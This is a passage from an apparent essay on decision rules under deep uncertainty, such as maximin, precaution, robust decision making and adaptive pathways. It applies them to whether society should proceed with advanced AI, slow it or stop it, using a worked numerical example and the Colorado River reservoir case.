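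The argument does not need astronomical stakes either. In Jones's models with a risk aversion of 2 or 3, faster growth alone does not justify a 5 percent risk of extinction, even without counting 10⁵² future lives. A society can therefore reject fanaticism and still have strong reasons to take a risk of several percent seriously, although estimates of that risk are unreliable.

Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, replies similarly to the charge of mugging, arguing that the worse a possible failure is, the less probable it must be before people can safely ignore it. He cites the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986. NASA's managers had aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of one in 100,000, while its engineers put the risk at about one in 100. For AI, he suggests commercial aviation's rate of roughly one serious accident per 10 million flights as a crude upper limit on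 the acceptable risk to humanity.

Price's principle is a good reason to investigate a danger, but his aviation standard is much stricter than expected value requires in the running example. At a risk of one in 10 million, Proceed is worse than Stop only if the catastrophe is at least about four million times as bad as the great benefit is good. People who count all future generations may accept that ratio, but it is probably too high for those who count only people alive today, many of whom would die without new cures.

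The value of the distant future matters most for people who think that an AI catastrophe is very unlikely. Suppose a sceptic is 95 percent sure of an argument that such a catastrophe is impossible, and thinks the risk would be 10 percent if the argument were wrong. By the formula from *Probing the Improbable*, the sceptic should put the risk at 0.5 percent. With the original payoffs, this is far below 5.2 percent, so Proceed is best. If the losses in a catastrophe are a hundred times larger, a 0.5 percent risk is enough to make Stop best.

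## Precaution and other rules that need no single probability

In the running example, a society that knows only that the chance of catastrophe lies between 2 and 30 percent cannot use expected value to choose between Proceed, Pace and Stop, because the best option changes at 5.2 and 20.7 percent, both within that range. Sometimes a range is enough. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, imagines a regulation that costs $100 million and brings benefits of between $150 million and $5 billion. A government should adopt it without knowing the exact figure, because even the lowest benefit exceeds the cost.

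Decision theorists have proposed several rules for such cases. Some use only the payoffs, and others use the whole range of probabilities.

### Rules that use only the payoffs

Maximin is the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst outcome is −1000 under Proceed, −300 under Pace and 0 under Stop, so maximin picks Stop. The rule needs very little information, because people only have to rank the outcomes, not say how much worse one is than another. But it ignores most of the table. Maximin would still pick Stop if the great benefit were a million times larger and Pace limited the loss in a catastrophe to 1.

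The minimax regret rule is to choose the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. An option's regret in a column is the gap between its payoff and the highest payoff in that column. If the technology turns out to be a great benefit, Proceed has the highest payoff, 400. Pace has a payoff of 300, so its regret is 100. Stop has a payoff of 0, so its regret is 400.

| Regret | Ordinary | Great benefit | Catastrophe | Largest |
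|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| **Proceed** | 0 | 0 | 1000 | 1000 |
| **Pace** | 3 | 100 | 300 | 300 |
| **Stop** | 10 | 400 | 0 | 400 |

This rule selects Pace because Pace's largest regret is the smallest of any option. Unlike maximin, the rule treats a lost benefit as a kind of harm.

Maximin and minimax regret can also give different answers about which option is cautious. In an example from Hansson, retold in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, a lake seems to be dying. Adding iron acetate might save it, might be unnecessary because the lake will recover anyway, or might fail. The chemical's harm to animals that drink the water counts as a loss of 5, and the death of the lake counts as a loss of 12. The worst possible loss is 17 with treatment and 12 without it, so maximin favors doing nothing. The largest regret is 5 for treating the lake when treatment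 is pointless and 7 for doing nothing when treatment would have saved it, so minimax regret favors treatment. Hansson thinks maximin gives the precautionary answer, because precaution means avoiding the worst outcome. Chisholm and Clarke prefer minimax regret because it gives some weight to lost benefits.

A weakness of minimax regret is that removing an option it rejects can change the choice between the others. Suppose the loss under Pace in a catastrophe is 350 instead of 300. The rule still picks Pace, since its largest regret of 350 is less than the 400 for Stop. Now suppose a law has already ruled out Proceed. The best available payoff in the "great benefit" column falls to 300, so the largest regret for Stop also falls to 300. That is less than the 350 for Pace, so the rule picks Stop. This change violates a standard consistency condition, which the philosopher Rush Stewart (2025)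 describes in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, that an acceptable option should stay acceptable when others become unavailable. Defenders can reply that regret is a comparison with what one could have done. Still, a lobby could exploit the rule by getting an option added to the agenda that nobody intends to choose.

People who know nothing about the probabilities sometimes treat all the outcomes as equally likely. Pace then has an expected value of (7 + 300 − 300) / 3, or about 2, which is slightly better than 0 for Stop and much better than −197 for Proceed. Sunstein calls this approach essentially arbitrary, and the ranking here does depend on how the outcomes are divided. If an analyst splits "catastrophe" into two columns with the same payoffs, one for accidents and one for deliberate misuse, the expected value of Pace drops to −73 and Stop becomes the best option, even though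 the technology is the same.

### Rules that use a range

The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler set out a rule in 1989 called maxmin expected utility. For each option, one finds the lowest expected value that it has anywhere in the range of probabilities, and then chooses the option for which this figure is highest. In the running example, no option does worse than at a 30 percent chance of catastrophe:

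- Proceed: 166 − 1400 × 0.30 = −254
- Pace: 124.2 − 600 × 0.30 = −55.8
- Stop: 0

The rule therefore picks Stop. It also explains the bets on Ellsberg's urn, in which 30 of the 90 balls are red and the rest are black or yellow. The chance of drawing black could be as low as zero, so a cautious person prefers to bet on red, which has a known chance of one third. The chance of drawing "red or yellow" could be as low as one third, so the same person prefers to bet on "black or yellow", which has a known chance of two thirds.

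The rule's choice here depends on the upper end of the range. If that were 20 percent instead of 30, Pace's lowest value would be 4.2 and the rule would select Pace. The 30 percent is only a round number. A real society using this rule would need a good way to decide whose estimates belong in the range, because one extreme estimate could determine the policy.

*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes this kind of pessimism, a response to not knowing the probabilities, from a dislike of risk that gives extra weight to bad outcomes even when the probabilities are known. The difference affects whether further research could change a decision. Evidence that the chance of catastrophe is exactly 10 percent would give someone who follows Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule a reason to switch from Stop to Pace, but someone who dislikes risk might still prefer Stop.

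The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a compromise between pessimism and optimism. One takes a weighted average of the worst and best values of each option, with a weight *a* on the worst. Applied to the expected values in the example, which run from −254 to 138 for Proceed and from −55.8 to 112.2 for Pace, this gives

Proceed: 138 − 392*a*

Pace: 112.2 − 168*a*

Stop: 0

Under Hurwicz's rule, Proceed and Pace score equally when the weight *a* is 25.8 / 224, or about 0.12. Pace and Stop score equally when *a* is 112.2 / 168, or about 0.67. The rule picks Pace for any weight between these two, including an even split.

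In this example, however, choosing a weight has the same effect as choosing a probability. A weight of *a* gives every option the expected value it would have if the chance of catastrophe were (2 + 28*a*) percent. The two weights above correspond to the earlier thresholds of 5.2 and 20.7 percent. People who disagreed about the probability will probably now disagree about how pessimistic to be. The rule may still help, since it lets them argue about how cautious to be without pretending to argue about a fact.

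### The precautionary principle

Governments rarely mention these rules by name and are more likely to cite the precautionary principle, a family of principles that allow or require protective action before a serious danger has been proved. Much of its appeal comes from cases such as asbestos, where regulators waited for proof that it caused lung disease, and the proof came too late for many people.

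The 1992 Rio Declaration, from a United Nations conference on the environment, contains a well-known weak form of the precautionary principle. Where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. This removes one excuse for doing nothing but gives no guidance on what to do. Critics call the weak form trivial because no reasonable person insists on complete certainty. But people do sometimes ask for proof that would come too late. The ambassador of Vanuatu, a small island state, said of conclusive proof, "The proof, we fear, will kill us," during climate negotiations in 1991.

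The strong form of the precautionary principle appears in a statement from a 1998 meeting of about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists at the Wingspread conference centre in the United States. The statement calls for precautionary measures whenever an activity threatens health or the environment, even if science has not fully established cause and effect, and it places the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this need not mean proving safety for certain, since a regulator can set a lower standard. Placing the burden on developers also gives them a reason to investigate dangers, which they may prefer not to do if a product counts as safe until someone proves otherwise.

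Other versions of the precautionary principle concern what to believe or assume while evidence is incomplete. A study can find an effect that does not exist or miss one that does, and making one error rarer usually makes the other more common. Scientists usually try hardest to avoid the first error, but some defenders of precaution want regulators to worry more about missing a real danger. In toxicology, for example, regulators often set a limit for people by taking a dose that seems acceptable in animals and dividing it by 100. They can do this without believing that people are 100 times more sensitive.

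### Gardiner's conditions for maximin

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner tried in 2006 to identify the cases in which maximin is a sensible form of precaution. He drew on John Rawls, who had used the rule in his theory of justice but thought it suited only special circumstances. Gardiner's version has four conditions:

1. People have no reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
2. They care relatively little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
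3. The other options have outcomes that they cannot accept.
4. The outcomes are realistic possibilities.

Gardiner illustrates the idea with a choice between two gambles. The first pays $100 or gets you shot, and the second pays $50 or gets you a slap on the wrist. If nobody knows how likely the bad outcomes are, the second is clearly better, because an extra $50 is not worth the risk of being shot.

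The fourth condition prevents people from stopping a project by citing far-fetched threats. According to the philosopher Jeroen Hopster, all scholars of the precautionary principle seem to agree that precaution requires a realistic threat. Hansson's procedure for mere possibility arguments is one way to check whether a threat is realistic.

Critics of maximin have long objected that only someone with unlimited aversion to risk would follow it. Sunstein rejects this objection when there really are no probabilities, because risk aversion describes how people respond to probabilities they have. He also discusses the objection that Gardiner's conditions make the principle trivial, since people should obviously avoid a catastrophe if they can do so while giving up almost nothing they care about.

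The philosopher Daniel Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, adds that such easy cases give no guidance for hard ones, because rival rules give the same answer in the easy cases. The running example supports him. Suppose the great benefit is worth only 15 under Proceed and 12 under Pace. Maximin, minimax regret and maxmin expected utility all pick Stop, and so does expected value whenever the chance of catastrophe is above about 3 percent. The rules give different answers only when the benefit is large, and then Gardiner's second condition fails.

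*There is no core to precaution* (2009) describes several precautionary practices from navigation that fit people's intuitions better than Gardiner's rule, and argues that nobody can rank them from weak to strong. If so, there may be no single principle behind sensible precautions.

### The charge of paralysis

Sunstein's best-known objection applies to the strong form of the precautionary principle. He argues in *The Paralyzing Principle* that there are risks on every side of a decision, so a principle that forbids risky steps ends up "forbidding every imaginable step, including no step at all". For example, banning a drug because it can kill some patients can lead to the deaths of others who need it.

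In the running example so far, Stop keeps the technology out of the world, so this problem does not arise. Suppose instead that others build it anyway, and that a society that stopped has less influence over how they build it and weaker defences when it goes wrong. Stop then yields −400 in a catastrophe. For simplicity, the other payoffs stay the same.

One formal version of strong precaution, by the philosopher Martin Peterson, removes every option with any chance of an outcome below a fixed level. If that level is −250, the principle leaves only Stop in the original table. In the new table, the worst outcomes are −1000, −300 and −400, so the principle removes all three options.

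Maximin does not break down in this way, because it compares the worst outcomes with one another. But its advice changes. Pace now has the least bad worst outcome, so a society that had banned the technology out of caution should, for the same reason, develop it slowly. The other rules respond as follows:

| Rule | Stop yields 0 in a catastrophe | Stop yields −400 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximin | Stop | Pace |
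| Minimax regret | Pace | Pace |
| Maxmin expected utility | Stop | Pace |
| Hurwicz, with equal weights | Pace | Pace |

The rules give different answers in this table because stopping is assumed to be perfectly safe. Whether that assumption is realistic for AI depends largely on rivalry between developers.

Some writers think inaction could have an even worse outcome. *Longtermists should worry about AI not being developed* argues that permanent technological stagnation would destroy humanity's potential and so be comparable to extinction. This would be a serious objection to a ban that nobody could ever lift, but a much weaker one to a ban that later generations could reconsider, because humanity would lose only the benefits of the intervening years.

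### Replies to the charge

Steel thinks several attempts to rescue the strong form fail. One is to ignore threats for which the evidence falls below some minimum. This removes fanciful dangers, but the contradiction returns whenever the evidence that the precaution itself causes harm also meets that minimum. Another is to consider only the salient danger. When a surgeon prescribes antibiotics, the salient danger is infection, so the principle doesn't forbid the prescription on the grounds that it might breed resistant bacteria. Steel replies that there is no good reason to ignore a plausible and serious harm. A third attempt is to argue that avoiding harm is a stricter duty than doing good. But regulating is also an action, so the stricter duty applies to the harm that a government's regulations cause.

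Steel's own solution relies on proportionality, the idea that a precaution should match the threat. He starts from the requirement that uncertainty must not be a reason for inaction against serious threats. Each version of the principle then specifies how bad the harm must be, how good the evidence must be, and what precaution follows. Proportionality adds two tests. *Consistency* requires that the version that recommends a precaution not also recommend against it. *Efficiency* requires choosing the cheapest precaution that passes the first test.

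Steel applies these tests to climate change. Unchecked warming could severely harm many millions of people. An effective carbon tax might reduce world output by 1 to 3.5 percent by 2050, which he does not consider a catastrophe. A principle against catastrophes can therefore recommend the tax without also forbidding it. Steel suggests that such a principle may be unable to justify a preventive war, because the war could be as disastrous as the threat.

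In the altered example, a version of the principle that rules out losses above 250 is inconsistent, because every option could lead to such a loss. A limit of 350 forbids Proceed and Stop but allows Pace. With the original payoffs, a limit of 350 allows both Pace and Stop, and efficiency favours Pace because it gives up less of the benefit. A limit of 250 leaves only Stop. Steel's method avoids the contradiction, but the choice depends on where people draw the line between a bad outcome and a catastrophe. The reviewer of his book in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* complains that Steel never draws that line clearly. Steel also doesn't explain how to compare a catastrophe for health with one for the economy.

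Stewart, generalising earlier results of Peterson's, raises a further difficulty for any principle that gives catastrophes absolute priority. He considers two conditions that contradict each other. The first is that if two options could each lead to a similar catastrophe, and one is sufficiently more likely to do so, that option is unacceptable. The second is that the riskier option is acceptable in at least one choice of this kind, for example because it also has a better chance of an excellent result. Because a single exception is enough for a contradiction, anyone who accepts the first condition must reject all such trade-offs. This holds even if people cannot compare all the probabilities or values involved.

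Stewart's alternative, which follows the philosopher Isaac Levi, is to weigh trade-offs first and apply caution second. A society first keeps every option that has the highest expected value at some probability in its range, then uses a cautious rule to choose among them. With a range of 2 to 30 percent, all three options in the original table survive the first step, and maximin picks Stop. With a range of 2 to 15 percent, Stop drops out because it has the highest expected value only above 20.7 percent, and maximin picks Pace. Used alone, maximin would pick Stop in both cases. The two-step method keeps some of maximin's caution, but new evidence can change its answer.

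### Sunstein's defence of precaution

Sunstein objects mainly to the strong, general form of the precautionary principle, although he is often cited as an opponent of the principle itself. In 2006 he argued that governments should pay something to keep their options open when a harm would be irreversible, and take special care over catastrophic risks. In his book *Laws of Fear*, he finds maximin appealing for extremely bad outcomes to which science cannot assign probabilities.

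He is more specific in his 2024 essay, where he writes that maximin makes most sense when the worst outcome of one option is much worse than that of the other, the possible gains do not differ hugely, and caution does not itself cause very large losses. Regulators can often judge whether these conditions hold without probabilities, provided they can say roughly how much worse one outcome is than another. In the table, this test supports Pace over Proceed more strongly than Stop over Pace. Moving from Proceed to Pace improves the worst outcome by 700 and gives up at most 100, while moving from Pace to Stop improves it by another 300 and may give up 300.

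Sunstein also warns against using maximin for every danger. A society that spent whatever was necessary to eliminate a thousand hazards with unknown chances of catastrophe might have nothing left for hazards that are less terrible but 90 percent likely. He wants regulators to consider the best outcomes as well, since a new technology may bring what he calls miracles. But he thinks strong protective measures are reasonable, even if some prove unnecessary, when the danger is a real catastrophe, the probabilities are unknown, and waiting to learn more would be unwise.

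### The proactionary principle

Max More, a philosopher and early leader of the transhumanist movement, which favours using technology to overcome human limits, proposed the proactionary principle in 2004 as an alternative to the precautionary principle. It starts from the freedom to innovate and places the burden of proof on people who want to restrict a technology. Under the principle, they should base their case on scientific evidence rather than public fears, and count the benefits that a restriction would prevent. Any restriction should be proportionate to the size and probability of the harm.

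More accepts that some dangers justify restrictions, so the principle does not always favor the option with the best possible outcome, which in the running example is Proceed because of the 400. If everyone agreed that the chance of catastrophe was 10 percent, a supporter of the principle who weighed expected gains and losses would choose Pace, and a moderate supporter of precaution could too.

The two sides disagree most when the evidence is weak. Assigning the burden of proof can then amount to making the decision. Suppose that Proceed is justified only if the chance of catastrophe is below 5.2 percent, and that the evidence narrows the chance no further than 2 to 30 percent. Neither developers nor regulators can prove which side of 5.2 percent it falls on. Full-speed development will therefore be illegal if developers must prove that the chance is below the threshold, and will continue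 if regulators must prove that it is above.

Both assignments are defensible. More's default protects people from officials who imagine dangers or want to shield existing businesses from competition. It works best when mistakes are local and reversible, because experience can then supply the missing proof. With an irreversible catastrophe, regulators may not get the evidence they need until it happens.

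### Precaution and advanced AI

*Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) uses precaution to require people who want to build AGI to show that the risks are manageable, but not to prohibit AGI outright. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) goes further and argues for conservative limits on development because nobody can reliably predict when AI systems will develop dangerous capabilities. It says that even a 10 percent chance of human extinction should be enough to motivate these limits. In the running example, a 10 percent chance justifies Pace but not Stop. Stopping is justified at that probability only if the loss would be much larger than the one in the table, or if slower development would do little to reduce it.

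*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) argues that international law already obliges states to regulate the risk of extinction from AI. In 2011, for example, a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea held that states sponsoring seabed mining must act on "plausible indications of potential risks". Druzin and colleagues think the warnings of many AI experts meet the usual threshold of serious or irreversible damage. But the law is less settled than their conclusion suggests. A World Trade Organization panel observed in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as a general principle of law, and in 2010 the International Court of Justice declined to treat a precautionary approach as reversing the burden of proof. Even if they are right, a duty to take precautions would not settle whether states should slow AI or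 stop it.

In a 2025 article, the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh identifies a problem with deciding what the principle applies to. Suppose that each of 100 successive AI systems adds a 0.2 percent chance of catastrophe. A regulator who considers one system at a time will see a small risk and a substantial benefit, and will approve each one. The whole series carries a risk of about 18 percent, which could easily justify precaution. Vredenburgh argues that the principle doesn't determine whether to assess each system or the whole series, and she doubts that politicians will choose the whole series. Regulators can partly avoid the problem by setting a policy for the whole series, as in the running example, instead of approving systems one by one, but they still have to decide where the series ends.

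Gardiner's conditions give a more exact test of whether maximin suits advanced AI. AI largely meets the first, since specialists and superforecasters give very different estimates of the probability of catastrophe and nobody has shown whose are right. However, the probabilities are not completely unknown if a range such as 2 to 30 percent is credible. AI meets the third condition because hardly anyone would accept a risk of human extinction in exchange for faster progress. It also meets the fourth, because evidence supports parts of the proposed mechanism and many informed people consider the danger real.

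The second condition, caring little about the gains, is the hardest to meet. In Jones's model with a risk aversion of 2, even infinite consumption adds little to the value of the future, so people who expect AI only to make them richer might care little about what they would lose by stopping it. Longer lives are worth much more, and someone with a fatal disease has far more at stake than the average person. Some philosophers instead take the condition to mean that no gain could outweigh the catastrophe. A person who thinks this about extinction can say that AI meets the condition however great its benefits.

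Maximin also needs a cautious option that guarantees an acceptable minimum. Stop provides one only if it keeps the technology out of the world, and only for people who can accept life as it is. Pace gives up much less of the benefit, but it still allows a loss of 300. If that loss includes extinction, Pace fails the third condition just as Proceed does. If the loss under slower development would instead be a damaged society that could recover, the case for Pace is much closer to the kind Gardiner had in mind.

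## Strategies that hold up in many futures

Maximin, minimax regret and the other rules in the previous section rank a fixed list of options. Analysts who plan water supplies and flood defences often try to improve the list as well. They test each option in many imagined futures, find where it fails, and use the failures to design a better one. They want a robust strategy, one that performs acceptably over a wide range of futures, even if it is the best in few of them.

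### Robust Decision Making

The best-known method of this kind, Robust Decision Making, grew out of a dispute at RAND about computer simulations of war. In 1982, while a British task force was sailing to retake the Falkland Islands from Argentina, sceptics challenged RAND's modellers to predict the fighting. The modellers declined because they thought their models provided insight, not predictions. The sceptics wondered what insight they could get from a model whose predictions nobody trusted. RAND researchers later answered that people can use a model too crude to predict the future to find which assumptions a plan depends on.

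Robust Decision Making starts with the options instead of with agreed assumptions:

1. The parties list their goals, their options and the things they are uncertain about. Analysts connect these in a computer model.
2. The analysts simulate every option in hundreds or thousands of futures, each with a different combination of values for the uncertain quantities.
3. They search the results for a short description of the futures in which an option misses its goals, such as "rainfall falls by a tenth and demand keeps growing".
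4. The parties compare what each option gains and gives up in those futures.
5. They revise the options to deal with the failures, add new futures, and repeat the process.

In an early application, RAND researchers compared four climate policies: a carbon tax, subsidies for low-carbon technology, both together, and neither. Their model had 30 uncertain quantities, including how fast new technologies become cheaper and how readily firms learn about them from one another. They generated 1,611 futures, choosing them to be as different as possible. All reproduced the economic history of 1950 to 2000, but their emissions in the middle of this century differed by up to a factor of ten, so a model's fit with the past was a poor guide to its accuracy about the future.

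The tax alone did best when climate damage was small and new technologies spread easily. The combination did best in most other futures, and was only slightly worse where the tax alone did better. People with quite different expectations could therefore accept the combination. The researchers had looked closely at only six of the 30 quantities, so they used a search algorithm to vary the others and look for a future that would overturn this conclusion, but found none.

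### Adaptive pathways

A strategy can also be robust because people change it as they learn. Dutch water planners developed a method for this, called adaptive pathways, after new national climate scenarios in 2006 made plans based on the old ones out of date. Planners using it first work out the conditions under which a policy would stop meeting its goals. If a dyke can cope with up to one metre of sea-level rise, that limit is the same in every climate scenario, and only the date when the sea reaches it changes.

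Planners then map the possible sequences of measures, with each measure taking over when the last one fails. They choose quantities to monitor, called signposts, and the values at which the next measure should begin, called trigger points.

A teaching example uses an invented river, the Waas, where low water stops shipping for 29 days in an average year. The planners want to reduce this to about seven days. In simulations of 30 futures, medium-sized ships solve the problem only briefly. Large-scale dredging or a switch to small ships works for a century in every future, but either would commit the region to a major measure it may not need yet. Small-scale dredging is cheaper and lasts for decades, though less long if the climate changes a lot. The planners therefore begin with small-scale dredging, monitor low flows, and keep the major measures available.

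A trigger has to come early enough to leave time for the next measure. If a barrier takes ten years to build, planners need the signal at least ten years before the old defences fail. Rare disasters, such as a once-in-a-century flood or an AI catastrophe, make poor signposts because they happen too seldom to show a trend in time. Useful signposts for AI would be things people can measure often, such as the share of AI research that AI systems carry out.

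Adaptive pathways work best when people can act faster than conditions change. Sea levels rise over decades, which gives engineers time to respond. If AI began to improve itself over months rather than decades, it could pass the trigger point before a government had drafted a law. A pathway for AI would therefore need measures prepared in advance, along with the legal authority to impose them.

### The Colorado River

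The Colorado River supplies about 40 million people in the United States and Mexico. Since a drought began in 2000, its two main reservoirs, Lake Powell and Lake Mead, have fallen to historically low levels, and the rules for operating them expire in 2026. The Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency that runs the dams, tested possible replacements in 400 futures, from wet ones to some that were 42 percent drier than the driest decade on record. It published the results in *Post-2026 Operational Guidelines and Strategies for Lake Powell and Lake Mead* (2026).

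One goal is to keep the surface of Lake Powell above 3,500 feet. At 3,490 feet, the dam can no longer generate electricity and may not be able to release water reliably. The table shows the largest planned cut in yearly deliveries and the share of the 400 futures in which the lake never falls below 3,500 feet from 2027 to 2039. It also gives the average river flow at which the lake would probably fall below that level at least once in the first ten years. Cuts and flows are in millions of acre-feet a year. An acre-foot is about 1,230 cubic metres.

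| Plan | Largest cut | Futures in which Lake Powell stays high enough | Flow at or below which it probably fails |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No Action | 0.6 | 4% | 19.6 |
| Basic Coordination | 1.48 | 19% | 11.9 |
| Supply Driven | 2.1 | 35% | 12.5 |
| Preferred | 3.6 | 58% | 10.1 |
| Enhanced Coordination | 3.0 | 81% | 9.3 |
| Maximum Operational Flexibility | 4.0 | 94% | 8.1 |

The last column can be compared with past flows. Flow averaged 11.8 from 2012 to 2021, the driest ten years on record, so Basic Coordination and Supply Driven would probably fail in conditions that have already occurred. The Preferred plan would probably fail only in a decade about 14 percent drier than that. The Bureau of Reclamation estimates that flow will average about 11.5 from 2017 to 2026, which would shrink this margin.

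The Maximum Operational Flexibility plan protects Lake Powell best, partly by cutting deliveries more heavily and releasing less water from the dam. The government instead chose the Preferred plan, which has smaller cuts on average but leaves the reservoir at more risk. No plan works well in the driest futures. Even the three most protective plans leave Lake Mead below its own critical level in about half of all months or more.

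The Preferred plan also works like an adaptive pathway. It sets limits and principles for ten years, and officials write detailed operating rules within them about every two years. If forecasts show Lake Powell falling below 3,500 feet or Lake Mead below 1,000 feet, officials must consult on further measures. The Interior Department (2026) adopted this framework on 21 August, along with rules for 2027 and 2028.

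The Bureau of Reclamation says its earlier reliance on probabilistic forecasts contributed to the present trouble, because the forecasts did not convey the real danger and left the reservoirs with too little protection. This supports the warning in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, 2025) that pursuing predictions can be counterproductive and sometimes dangerous.

The case gives less support to another of his claims, that these methods can repair broken conversations between experts, decision-makers and the public (Lempert, 2025, *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*). The seven states that share the river had a 2012 study that used Robust Decision Making across 23,508 futures. It identified the droughts that would leave the lower states short of water and noted that similar ones had already happened. For the 2026 decision, the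 federal government spent four years consulting and gave the public an online tool for designing plans. The states still did not agree on long-term rules. They may have understood the trade-offs better, but each still had a reason to want the others to take the cuts.

### Failure conditions in the running example

The same approach can be tried on Proceed, Pace and Stop. So far, the example has assumed that a catastrophe under Pace brings a loss of 300. Let d stand for this loss, so that d is 0 if slower development prevents all the damage and 1000 if it prevents none. As before, p is the chance of catastrophe and the chance of an ordinary outcome is 60 percent. The expected value of Pace is then

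124.2 − (300 + d)p.

Proceed is still worth 166 − 1400p, and Stop is worth 0. Comparing the three shows when Pace is no longer the best option.

| Chance of catastrophe | Pace is best if d is below | Loss that Pace must prevent, out of 1000 |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2% | never best | – |
| 5% | 264 | 736 |
| 10% | 682 | 318 |
| 20% | 321 | 679 |
| 30% | 114 | 886 |

To be the best option, Pace has to prevent the least harm when the probability of catastrophe is around 12 percent, and the most near the two ends of the range. Proceed is more attractive when catastrophe is unlikely, and below 3.8 percent it beats Pace even if Pace prevents all the damage. When catastrophe is likely, Pace has to be almost as safe as Stop to beat it.

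If d is 250, Pace is best at every probability from 5 to 22 percent, so people who disagree about where p lies in that range don't need to settle it. They do need to find out how much harm a speed limit would prevent, which depends partly on how long dangerous faults go unnoticed and whether developers could correct them in the time gained. These questions are also hard, but researchers can study them with existing systems, whereas nobody can observe how often AI ends in catastrophe.

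A small version of the full method uses 16 futures, which combine four chances of catastrophe (2, 10, 20 and 30 percent) with four values of d (100, 300, 600 and 1000). An option counts as acceptable in a future if its expected value is within 60 of the best option's. Pace is acceptable in 13 futures, Stop in 10 and Proceed in 8. Pace is the best option in only six futures, but it is robust because it does reasonably well in most of the 16.

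In all three futures where Pace fails, catastrophe is likely and slower development does little to reduce the damage. This suggests starting with Pace and switching to Stop if slower development turns out not to limit the damage much. Suppose switching in time leaves society 10 units worse off than Stop would have. If society switches whenever d is 600 or more, the strategy is acceptable in 14 of the 16 futures. It fails in the two where catastrophe has only a 2 percent chance, because society gives up a valuable technology to avoid a small risk. If society switches only when the chance of catastrophe is also at least 20 percent, the strategy is acceptable in all 16.

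This result assumes that society learns both facts before the catastrophe and can still stop. If the catastrophe itself is the first clear evidence that slower development does not work, the revised strategy is no better than ordinary Pace.

### Who chooses the futures and defines failure

Analysts' choice of futures can change the result. If the small analysis above left out the 20 and 30 percent chances of catastrophe, Proceed would be acceptable in all eight remaining futures. The choice also affects other rules. The best option under minimax regret was Pace in the original table, but it is Stop across the 16 futures, because a speed limit achieves nothing in some of the added ones.

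There was a similar dispute over the Colorado River. According to Aspen Journalism's *Colorado River experts say some management options don’t go far enough* (2026), some experts and water managers objected that the draft plans used flow estimates that did not allow for future scarcity. A drier set of futures would lower every plan's success rate. The Preferred plan's 58 percent is therefore the share of the 400 futures in which it succeeds, and reading it as a chance of success assumes that those futures are equally likely.

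Failure conditions depend less on this choice. A finding that a plan probably fails when the average flow is 10.1 or less remains useful however many dry futures the analysts include, as long as they include some. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Approach to Hydrologic Uncertainty* (2026) therefore treats the search for such conditions and the counting of successes as separate analyses.

Another safeguard is to let opponents add futures. This can go too far, since almost any strategy fails in some future that a determined critic can invent. In an online discussion of *Model-Based Policy Analysis under Deep Uncertainty*, a defender of these methods accepted that the choice of scenarios can be arbitrary and that wildly unrealistic worst cases would be counterproductive, but replied that researchers have techniques for selecting relevant scenarios, though these still require judgement. Hansson's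 procedure for mere possibility arguments could help with that judgement, but no procedure can include a future that nobody has thought of.

Calling a strategy "robust" can also hide a value judgement. In the small analysis, the judgement is that falling up to 60 short of the best option is acceptable. If the tolerance is raised to 140, Stop is acceptable in all 16 futures and Pace in only 14. Someone who cares little about forgone benefits will choose the larger tolerance and find Stop robust, but someone with a fatal disease will not. Both use the same calculation but disagree about how large a shortfall is acceptable.

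A strategy can be robust for a group and still treat some of its members harshly. The federal plan for the Colorado River protects the dams in many futures, but it could also bring the cuts described in *Interior advances Colorado River plan with 'draconian' cuts for Arizona* (Snider, 2026). Snider expected that the plan might lead to a legal fight. Similarly, an analysis of AI that totalled gains and losses across a society could favour a strategy that puts most of the harm on patients waiting for cures or on workers whose jobs disappear. Analysts can report results for each group separately, but someone still has to decide whose losses matter most.

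### Proposals for AI governance

Several writers want governments to use these methods for AI. *Rebooting AI Governance* makes the general case, arguing partly that AI policy has to deal with a system of both technology and people. *Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI* proposes software that would generate thousands of scenarios, so that researchers could design policies that work in almost all of them. It suggests first modeling the parts of the system that interest many research groups. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) recommends giving regulators the resources to act early and expand their response, adapting rules quickly as conditions change, and setting risk thresholds that account for how complex systems behave.

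Some recent work at RAND has the same aim without the simulations. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) argues that the United States should prioritize avoiding strategic disaster on the way to AGI, whatever course AI takes, and keeping as many long-term options open as possible. The strategy is not designed to win the race to advanced AI or to slow progress towards it. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) calls for resilience and risk management to be central to national AI strategy.

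Nobody appears to have published a full Robust Decision Making analysis of whether to proceed with advanced AI, slow it or stop it. The main obstacle is probably the lack of a suitable model connecting a limit on the speed of AI development to the harm it would prevent. Planners on the Colorado River can simulate how much water a rule would leave in each reservoir because they know the size of the reservoirs and have flow records going back to 1906. Researchers could still build a rough model for AI and vary its assumptions widely, as in the climate study. But that study could discard futures that conflicted with fifty years of economic data, and there is no such record for AI catastrophes. The range of results might be too wide to help anyone choose.

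Exercises with human players can fill part of this gap. Rich Girven describes simulations of a world approaching AGI, in which participants test their assumptions and look for policies that hold up under uncertainty. Such exercises can show where experts disagree and how their decisions change as technological progress speeds up, both of which modelers would have to assume. But a group can play only a few futures, so these exercises cannot map the conditions under which a policy fails.

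### Resilience and "normal" technology

Some measures look worthwhile under almost any assumption about AI. Narayanan and Kapoor built a policy programme around them in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They use "normal" to mean that AI is a tool people can keep under control and that its effects will spread over decades. The word does not imply that AI will matter little, since they count even electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

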